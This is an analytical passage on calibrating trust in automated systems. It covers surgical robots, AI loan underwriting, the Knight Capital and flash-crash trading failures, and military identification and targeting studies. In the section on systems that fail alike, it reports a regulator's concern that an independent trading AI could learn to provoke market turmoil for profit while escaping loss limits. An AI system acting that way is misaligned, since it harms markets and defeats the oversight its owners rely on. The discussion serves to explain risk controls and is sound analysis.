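Patients have even less information for judging surgical robots. In 2017 a European Commission survey asked 27,901 people in the European Union how they would feel about having a robot operate on them. *Do People Trust in Robot-Assisted Surgery?* (Torrent-Sellens, Jiménez-Zarco and Saigí-Rubió, 2021) analysed the answers of 26,592 of them. People who had used robots at home or at work were more likely to feel positive about it, with about 13% higher odds for each step up a three-step scale of experience.

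Using a robot at home or in a factory gives a person almost no evidence about how well another robot would operate on them. Trust in robotic surgery that comes from such use has poor specificity, in Lee and See's terms, because it attaches to robots as a whole. The effect of robot use on trust was small, and 88% of the people surveyed had never used a robot. The paper also reports that people with better attitudes to robots trusted robotic surgery less. This strange result may only mean that low numbers on the survey's attitude scale stood for positive attitudes, so it is safer to set it aside.

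In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 recent surgery patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee about robots that could perform parts of an operation without the surgeon's direct control. Of these patients, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have such an operation. Their willingness depended on what the robot would control. While 43% were that willing to let it control the instruments (the paper's abstract says 46%), only 14% were that willing to let it make decisions that could leave them disabled. Several said they would accept the robot for removing an appendix but not for heart or brain surgery.

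These numbers are rough because fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers approached took part, none of them was deciding about a real operation, and the interviewers first described some benefits of the technology. The patients' reasons are more informative than the percentages.

Many of them based their trust on the surgeon. They said they would be more inclined to accept the robot if their surgeon recommended it or explained it thoroughly, and all of them expected the surgeon to be in the room. One woman said she would ride in an autonomous car but would want a human making the final decision while she was under anaesthetic. Some worried, however, that surgeons would come to depend on the robot and lose the skill to take over if it failed, and one asked, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?"

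A patient who can't assess a robot can sensibly rely on the surgeon's opinion. The surgeon has training, knows the patient's case, and may have used the machine many times. But her recommendation is reliable only if her own trust in the machine is well calibrated, and she may have other reasons for making it. The same surgeon performed both operations in the TruDi lawsuits. Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. A patient would have had to search a federal database to learn of these payments. They don't show that he used the system for the wrong reasons, and his lawyer said he couldn't comment.

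Patients who want a surgeon in the room also assume that she would notice if the robot went wrong. Wu and colleagues gave them a list of 18 things they might want to know before agreeing to an operation. Almost all wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot, 86% asked about the team's experience, and 74% asked how the surgeon would fix a failure. The list did not include how often the surgeon catches the robot's mistakes. Few hospitals could tell them, because measuring this would mean deliberately showing surgeons errors, as Morais and colleagues did.

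## Lenders, investors and trading systems

A surgeon may never learn whether the software's advice was right. People in finance usually get a measurable result, but the wait varies widely. A lender waits months to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An investor can check returns every day, but a good return may be luck. A trading firm sees its gains and losses within seconds, sometimes too fast for anyone to act on them.

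### What a loan officer can add

Algorithms can do better than people at lending when each works alone. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters' loans and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on riskier and more complicated ones, where a bank might have expected human judgment to help most.

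A loan officer who sees the algorithm's recommendation could still improve on it, but only by catching a mistake or by using information the algorithm lacks, such as a report that the applicant's largest customer is about to close. If he has only the file the algorithm used, his disagreement is more likely to be an error.

Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on demand forecasting, summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science*. They found that people take much the same weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they have useful private information. Calibrated coarsening tries to offset this habit.

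Suppose a bank approves loans when the chance of repayment is at least 90%, and an officer always averages the model's estimate with his own.

| What the officer knows | Model's estimate | His estimate | Halfway | His decision | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what is in the file, which the model reads better | 94% | 80% | 87% | Reject | Approve |
| The largest customer is closing, which the model doesn't know | 97% | 85% | 91% | Approve | Reject |

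The officer relies on the model too little in the first case and too much in the second. Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced the problem by telling people which inputs the algorithm used. With that information, the officer could check whether the model already accounts for the fact that worries him.

### Letting lenders adjust the model

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether such knowledge improves lending in practice. The lenders were 428 companies that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. All subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score customers and recommend a credit limit for each.

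At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider on their screens, initially set to the recommended limit, with instructions to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. They could still depart from it, but often only within company rules or with a manager's approval, so the experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less.

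Lenders with the slider departed further from the recommendations but did not lend more overall. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted some credit to customers with lower scores. Their customers' late payments still fell by 13% more than the other group's over the next two months.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts. For publicly listed companies, and for private ones with accounts on sites such as Facebook or LinkedIn, extra discretion made no detectable difference to late payments. Knowing a customer personally helped when little other information was available, but public sources apparently gave the model enough information about these companies.

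When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. They may have accepted the risk to win business, since their total orders grew much more than the other group's. A model trained only to predict late payment would score that choice as an error.

Two months is a short time in lending, and most of the late payments were less than 30 days overdue, so the experiment can't tell us whether the adjusted limits led to fewer serious losses. But its random assignment shows that some overrides contained real information.

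### Officers' terms against the AI's

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company whose loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020. An AI then made them alone until mid-2023. The company brought officers back to work alongside the AI after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which stopped the AI from charging risky borrowers more, and after competition pushed it towards small businesses that were harder to assess from data.

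The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application to an officer at random. The officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, sets the final terms and writes down the reasons.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

| Average | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
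|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' terms earned about 9% more per loan, but this is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks. The officers lent 27% more on average, and Chen and colleagues found that this explained most of the difference in profit. They discounted repayments at the low rate banks charge one another, so almost any extra lending that borrowers repaid would have counted as a gain. A rule that raised all of the AI's limits by a quarter might have produced much of the extra profit.

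The profit on the AI's terms is also an estimate. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on either set of terms. For the roughly 61% of loans that the AI had recommended rejecting, they assumed that the company would have lent the money elsewhere at the average rate, with the same repayment record as the original loan. The estimate therefore leaves out any benefit from turning away borrowers who went on to default. The company rarely lost the money it had lent, so this omission matters less than it would at most lenders. It pursued debts hard, sometimes by contacting borrowers' relatives, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. A lender with more defaults could get the opposite result.

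Comparing loans is more useful than looking at the officers' average contribution, which was only 0.21 percentage points of the amount lent. The officers' changes lowered the estimated profit on about 43% of loans. The table shows how their contribution differed between loans with and without certain features, in the same unit. Most of these differences are large relative to the average.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution |
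|---|---|
| Officer noted that the family would help to repay | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote unusually long comments | +0.37 |
| Officer approved it during the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Officer asked for data the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues on approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same home town | −1.00 |
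| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The useful comments recorded things a database would probably miss. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation, which was now finished. Sharing a home town with a borrower seems mainly to have made officers lenient, though it could in principle have given them inside knowledge too.

Chen and colleagues treat the loans to people who had also borrowed elsewhere as evidence of algorithm aversion, because the company's screen flagged these cases and the officers should have known that the AI handled them better. But the officers may have trusted the AI as much as usual and been worse at complicated cases, as the car underwriters were. Asking for data the AI had already processed is a more direct sign of distrust, but its effect became too uncertain to rely on once the researchers accounted for the other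 features.

In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on both how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted, with equal weight on each. Afterwards, comments about family support and business prospects added more value, and the home-town penalty faded. But the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion and fatigue grew. With more to lose from a bad loan, officers may have relied more on their own judgment, even where it was worse than the AI's. Every officer moved to the new policy at once, so other changes between the two halves of the year could have contributed to these results.

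### Disagreeing at the right time

An officer without private information can still help by noticing the algorithm's mistakes. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. In all four combinations, the joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

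The experiment varied the information on the screen. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Arizona State University that showing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but did change which recommendations they rejected. The university described the result as showing that loan officers did better when encouraged to question the AI, but the experiment did not test encouragement.

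The most useful clue for evaluators was self-contradiction, the researchers' term for when the algorithm's reasons don't fit together. For example, the algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record as the main factors. An evaluator can spot this without having more information about the applicant than the algorithm had. Decisions did not improve when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm only because they assessed loans differently, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

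According to Lu, the corrections mostly led to approvals for good applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without significantly increasing risky approvals. But the algorithm was already very accurate, so the benefit came from a small number of cases. A manager who knew only that disagreement improves lending, and therefore set staff a target for overrides, would probably lose money.

A related experiment suggests that explanations alone are not enough. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), a study with a large Asian microloan company, found that evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations. With both, they significantly reduced defaults. The explanations seem to have prompted evaluators to look again at details they had passed over, which they could do only if they had those details. The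 two experiments differ on whether people add value without explanations, but in both, explanations helped most when people used them to direct their own checking.

### Investors and luck

Investors usually choose between advisers rather than individual decisions, and they judge the advisers by their returns. In one laboratory experiment, university students chose ten times between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. In each session, the manager was the student who had scored best on financial knowledge and numeracy.

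After each choice, the manager and the algorithm made six investments. Each time, they could buy a bond that paid €3 for certain or a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock was equally likely to be good or bad, and its type stayed the same for all six investments. A good stock had a 70% probability of paying €5, and a bad one had a 30% probability. Nobody knew which type it was, but its payments were evidence. The algorithm updated the odds correctly after each payment and picked whichever investment had the higher expected payment.

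The students showed no sign of algorithm aversion. At first, 56% chose the algorithm over the human manager, and by the last round 63% did. When the algorithm and the manager charged different fees, more than 80% picked the cheaper one. The students reacted to losses in the same way whether the algorithm or the manager had made the investment, so the algorithm's mistakes did not reduce their trust more than the manager's did.

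Filiz and colleagues (2021) got a different result when people forecast whether a share price would rise or fall. The algorithm was right 70% of the time, and people guessing for themselves did little better than chance, yet many kept using their own forecasts. Overconfidence could explain this aversion to the algorithm, as it partly did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, because the alternative was the person's own judgment. It could not explain aversion in the fund-manager experiment, where the alternative was another student's judgment. The aversion in the share-price experiment weakened as people gained experience.

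The students who chose between the manager and the algorithm moved towards the algorithm only slowly, because they confused luck with skill. A good stock pays €3.80 on average, so buying it is right, but three times in ten it pays €1, less than the bond. The students mostly judged each investment by what it paid rather than by whether it was a sensible decision, which psychologists call outcome bias.

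The same problem is far worse with real investments. Suppose one fund beats another by an average of μ percentage points a year, and the yearly gap between them varies around that average with a standard deviation of σ. The number of years before the average gap is twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck, is

n = (2σ / μ)²

If the better of two funds is ahead by 1 point a year on average and the gap varies by 5 points from year to year, it takes 100 years of returns to identify it reliably. An investor who switches after two bad years is reacting almost entirely to noise. Checking returns every day doesn't help much, because it adds more noise along with the information.

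Investors can check some investment advice without waiting for returns. Bianchi and Brière (2024; also summarised in the *Management Science* introduction) studied an automated adviser that alerted people when their portfolios had drifted too far from their chosen mix, which an investor can confirm by looking at the portfolio. People who used the adviser rebalanced more often and earned higher returns, and leaving the final decision to them instead of automating it cost very little.

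### A banker's name on the advice

When customers can't judge advice by its results, they may judge it by who gives it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

1. The researchers built a machine-learning model that produced advice on the loans.
2. Bankers saw the model's advice and had the final say over a second version. They changed the kind of advice given, but its average quality did not suffer.
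3. Customers visiting a branch received money to invest, judged the risks and made a first decision.
4. They then received the AI's advice, the bankers' version labelled as joint work, or the bankers' version labelled as human, and made a final decision.

Customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI more than advice from the AI alone, especially on riskier loans. But they followed advice labelled "joint" and advice labelled "human" about equally, which suggests they didn't think a banker and an AI made a better team than either alone. In a further online experiment, the banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice, but there was no evidence that they thought it was more accurate.

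The customers were better off because the advice was good and they had been using too little of it. But their trust was no better calibrated, since a banker's name would presumably have made them follow bad advice more closely too. Yang and colleagues write that a human with the final say can reduce customers' aversion to algorithmic advice "for better or worse". A bank could use the same method to sell poor investments.

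Human advisers are sometimes less persuasive than algorithms. In an experiment by Kormylo and colleagues (2025), people who risked betrayal by an adviser rejected advice from human experts, and their earnings dropped by 20%. They did not reject advice from algorithms, although the money at stake was the same. A customer who suspects that a banker is earning commission might therefore prefer advice from an algorithm.

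### Knight Capital

Trading systems give the fastest and clearest feedback in finance, but their owners may be unable to act on it in time. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, one of the largest US stockbrokers, bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes. Knight first put the loss at about $440 million, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, later put it at more than $460 million in its order on the failure.

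The software took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July, Knight's staff installed new code on its eight servers so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

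A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing an error message that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

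The engineers then had to diagnose the fault while it was happening. They removed the new code, a sensible first guess at the cause, from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well, and the losses accelerated.

By the time Knight stopped the system, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. These positions had grown by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. They built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. At the average rate, an automatic block at the limit would have stopped the trading within a second.

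### The flash crash

Unlike Knight's software, which malfunctioned, most of the programs involved in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 followed their owners' instructions. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report that September. Much of the report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

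1. At 2:32 pm, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. At about 2:41 they began selling them again, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
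3. Other buyers became scarce. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The E-mini had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes.
4. At 2:45:28, the exchange's safety mechanism stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered.
5. Meanwhile, sharp price moves had triggered automatic pauses in many firms' systems for trading individual shares. Some firms then withdrew from the market while their staff worked out what was happening. With few real offers left, orders met placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000.
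6. By about 3:00, most shares had returned to normal prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That is usually true, so someone who had watched the program on ordinary days would have had good reason to trust it. But when computers began trading the same contracts among themselves, high volume no longer meant that there were plenty of buyers. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours.

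How much the fund's program contributed is still disputed. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with trying to push prices down that day by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the market, though he can't have been the only cause of the crash either.

### Why trading firms use limits and halts

Knight's engineers noticed the problem quickly but misdiagnosed it. A loss limit doesn't require a diagnosis, because it stops the system once losses, positions or the number of orders pass a set level.

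The costs justify stopping a system on very weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a needless halt costs a firm $50,000 in missed business, and letting a faulty system run costs $50 million. By the earlier threshold formula, the firm should halt the system whenever it thinks the chance of a fault is above 50,000 / 50,050,000, or about 0.1%. A trader who has seen the system make money all year will rarely feel even that much doubt, and may be embarrassed to stop it for nothing. Setting a limit in advance lets the firm decide when to stop while nobody is under pressure.

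Regulators now require some of these controls. An SEC rule adopted after the flash crash requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. US exchanges also pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too far too quickly. They halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near closing time. If it reaches 20%, they close the market for the day.

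Halts can also do damage. In the flash crash, each firm had good reason to pause, but when many paused together, sellers had nobody to trade with. Investors who see a halt coming may also rush to sell before it. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5% and 7%. The market hit both levels on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. The two levels were so close that the first halt may have encouraged people to sell before the second.

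Human judgment is still necessary, but people can exercise it at calmer times, when they set the limits beforehand and when they decide after a halt whether it is safe to restart. A badly chosen limit can fail to prevent harm. For example, an AI agent that pays a company's bills might have a cap on each payment and still make thousands of small wrong ones, much as Knight's router did its damage through small orders. The company would also need a cap on the total.

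### Systems that fail alike

A firm's own limits can't protect it from other firms' systems making the same mistake at the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned in April 2025 that if many lenders use AI models with a common weakness, they could all misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In markets, similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis.

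The committee also considered more independent trading systems. Such a system might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone having intended this. The firm's managers could trust the system more because of its excellent results. A loss limit wouldn't help, since the system would be making money.

Supervisors cannot yet easily see these risks building up. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked comparable data. It highlighted firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers.

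Shared models also affect borrowers. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 15% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject a good applicant is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. If all three use the same model, the chance is 15%. Real lenders fall between these two cases, because even separately built models often learn from similar data.

Lenders that use different models can also learn from one another's mistakes. When one of them approves applicants its rivals reject, and those borrowers repay, the rivals lose business and have a reason to re-examine their models. If every lender used the same model, they would all reject those applicants, and nobody would find out that they would have repaid.

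## Soldiers and weapon systems

A trading firm that halts a system that is working properly loses some business. An air-defence crew that ignores a correct warning may die, and one that acts on a false warning may kill people on its own side. An officer who reviews a list of ground targets rarely faces immediate danger from rejecting a strike, so evidence about air-defence crews may not apply to these officers, or vice versa.

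### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

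The battery crew's one available check was the identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder that allied aircraft carry, which replies automatically to a coded radio query. The crew queried the Tornado and got no reply. Its transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

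The missing reply added little to what the crew already knew, because the computer had used it in classifying the aircraft. A surgeon who relies on a virtual boundary to catch a bad registration has the same problem.

The computer's criteria were also very broad, because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria do the most harm when real missiles are rare. If a battery's radar tracks 20,000 friendly flights and one real missile, and the computer mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000, it will produce about two false missile labels and one true one. A crew that sees the label is then twice as likely to be looking at a friendly aircraft as at a missile.

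Even a crew that knew this might be right to fire. If failing to fire at a real missile would kill three times as many people as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the earlier formula puts the threshold for firing at 25%, and the label is right 33% of the time. Tighter criteria would have solved that problem, but better-calibrated crews wouldn't have.

Whether the crew showed automation bias depends on the definition. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry counted this training among the causes, and found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the term for people who had access to contrary evidence, and this crew had very little. Their communications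 equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could contact headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought that more information about the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Patriot misclassified a second coalition aircraft during the same war, and the two shootings killed three people in all.

### What the Vincennes crew saw

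On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried AEGIS, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them.

Writers on automation often contrast the Patriot case with that of the *Vincennes*, whose crew, they say, rejected a correct machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew failed to recognise this. The official record supports only part of that account. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system's sensor data were accurate. But he added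 that nobody had ever advertised AEGIS as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was the crew's job.

| What the crew believed | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was an F-14 fighter, because it sent a military IFF code | The airliner sent a civilian code, and the military one probably came from another aircraft |
| It was descending | It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
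| No airliner was due | Flight 655 was 27 minutes late |
| It ignored repeated radio warnings | It did not answer them |

The mistake about the code came from a quirk of the equipment. An operator had pointed the IFF query at the airport, which the Iranian military also used, and the query would not follow the airliner after takeoff unless he moved it by hand. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he attributed a signal from a plane on the ground to the airliner. AEGIS picked up the civilian code, but the officer in charge of air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft used both civilian and military codes, so he couldn't rule out an F-14. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark and Dubai and Bandar Abbas were in different time zones.

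The crew plainly contradicted their system only on the aircraft's altitude. The altitude reports reaching the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then one man began calling out that it was descending, and three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. The investigators could not explain this. The cause may have been the anchoring seen among radiologists, since by then nearly everyone in the room had accepted that the aircraft was a fighter.

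Accounts differ on how much the error mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that mistaken readings led the captain to judge the plane a threat. Crowe doubted that the reported altitude determined the decision to fire, because the captain made it only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent and would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile anyway. Crowe was the country's most senior military officer, judging his own forces, and there is no way to test whether the captain would have fired without the error.

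The crew misread some data and attached other data to the wrong aircraft, and the captain relied on his colleagues' reports, which he had little time to check. Algorithm aversion is a poor description of this, because the crew had no machine verdict of "airliner" to reject. Crowe's proposed remedies fit these errors better than a campaign to increase trust in AEGIS would have. He wanted the main screen to separate crucial information from the rest, and suggested considering a display that would show "ascending" or "descending".

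### How the Army and Navy set up their systems

Patriot and AEGIS offer similar degrees of automation. At the highest setting, each fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army used Patriot with how the US Navy used AEGIS.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors take part in identifying each aircraft |
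| Training | Critics said it stressed rote drills over judgment | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment may be faulty |
| Responsibility | Crews learned to trust the system | The manual put the burden on the operators |

The Army chose its default because Patriot's main targets were ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion. But the default carried over to slower settings. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot required a person's approval to fire, and an operator approved a wrong identification.

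The comparison can't establish which approach is safer. It rests on a handful of disasters, without any count of how often crews on either side made the right decision, and the Navy manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes*. The two services could also act alike under pressure. Under the manual, Navy crews were supposed to have other aircraft look at a contact that gave no IFF reply, but if time was short, they were to assume it was an enemy. A Navy crew following that rule might well have fired at the Tornado too.

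### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Accident inquiries cover only decisions that went wrong, but experiments can also count the ones that went right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

1. People learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback.
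2. They then identified ten more aircraft with parts of the picture hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each.
3. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI made a suggestion. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.
4. People kept their answer or changed it.

The researchers also scored people on how familiar they were with AI, how much they knew about it and how much they had used it. The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed their answer after advice from an AI.

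| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about the right amount.

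The table alone doesn't support the last step, because it doesn't separate right advice from wrong. The most knowledgeable people changed their answers even less often than complete beginners, which could just as well mean they were the most averse. A separate result helps Horowitz and Kahn's case. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share whose changes were for the better rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Few people were at the top of the scale, though, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

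Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice question wrong changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

### Cadets against the public

For *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

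| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer (automation bias) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The second and third rows are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The two groups' trust scores were nearly the same, so a questionnaire would have missed most of this difference.

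The algorithm aversion figures probably mean less than they seem to. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds between them, and an AI gave the advice in about 44% of rounds. That makes roughly 520 rounds, and the cadets' percentages are based on 516, so the count appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose correct answer the AI confirmed had nothing to change, but would still be counted as rejecting good advice. Since the AI was right about half the time, someone who identified every aircraft correctly would score about 50% for algorithm aversion. The figures therefore don't show whether cadets and civilians are equally reluctant to accept a useful correction.

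The difference in automation bias looks reliable, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. People weren't assigned to West Point at random. The cadets all attended an American academy, more of them were men (72%, compared with 43% of the public group), and more had studied science or engineering. They also took the test three years later than the public did, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The public group scored 52% during practice on a question with two possible answers, barely better than chance. Some may have been guessing or not trying, which would give them little reason to stick to their first answer.

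The cadets paid more attention than the public to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers after 8.5% of suggestions from an adviser described as extensively tested and 4.6% of those from one described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible for an officer, but it couldn't help in this experiment because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

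Paul Lushenko has studied how American military personnel view AI, partly through a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary cases whose features vary at random. Kahn and colleagues summarise his work as finding that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. Consistent with this, the cadets were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI, but also to worry about its dangers and to doubt that it is more accurate than people. These opinions, like trust scores, may not predict what officers do.

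### Approving strikes on an AI's word

Besides identifying aircraft, military AI now searches intelligence data and recommends people or buildings to attack. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested how 2,015 Israeli military personnel responded to it in two experiments. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

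*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which people were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. Giving them more detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations, but says that legal scholars should stop assuming, in light of it, that commanders will defer to machines.

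This is the most direct evidence on the question, since the participants were military personnel and the software copied a system in use. It contradicts the claim that soldiers prefer software's recommendations to people's, but soldiers could still approve too many of both. Suppose officers approve 90% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 80% of those that software recommends, whether or not the target is real. They would show algorithm aversion and still approve 80% of the strikes that the software wrongly recommends.

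This reluctance may not be a fault, though "aversion" also implies that it is. Like the surgeon who ignores an overlay near arteries, an officer is right to demand more certainty when a mistake would do more harm, whether a person or software recommended the target. It would be a fault to demand more certainty from the software than from an equally accurate analyst.

Closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement. As with other explanations, the added detail may have helped officers spot weak cases, or it may only have made them more willing to approve strikes. To find out, researchers would have to include targets they knew were wrong and compare how many of the wrong targets officers rejected with and without the detail.

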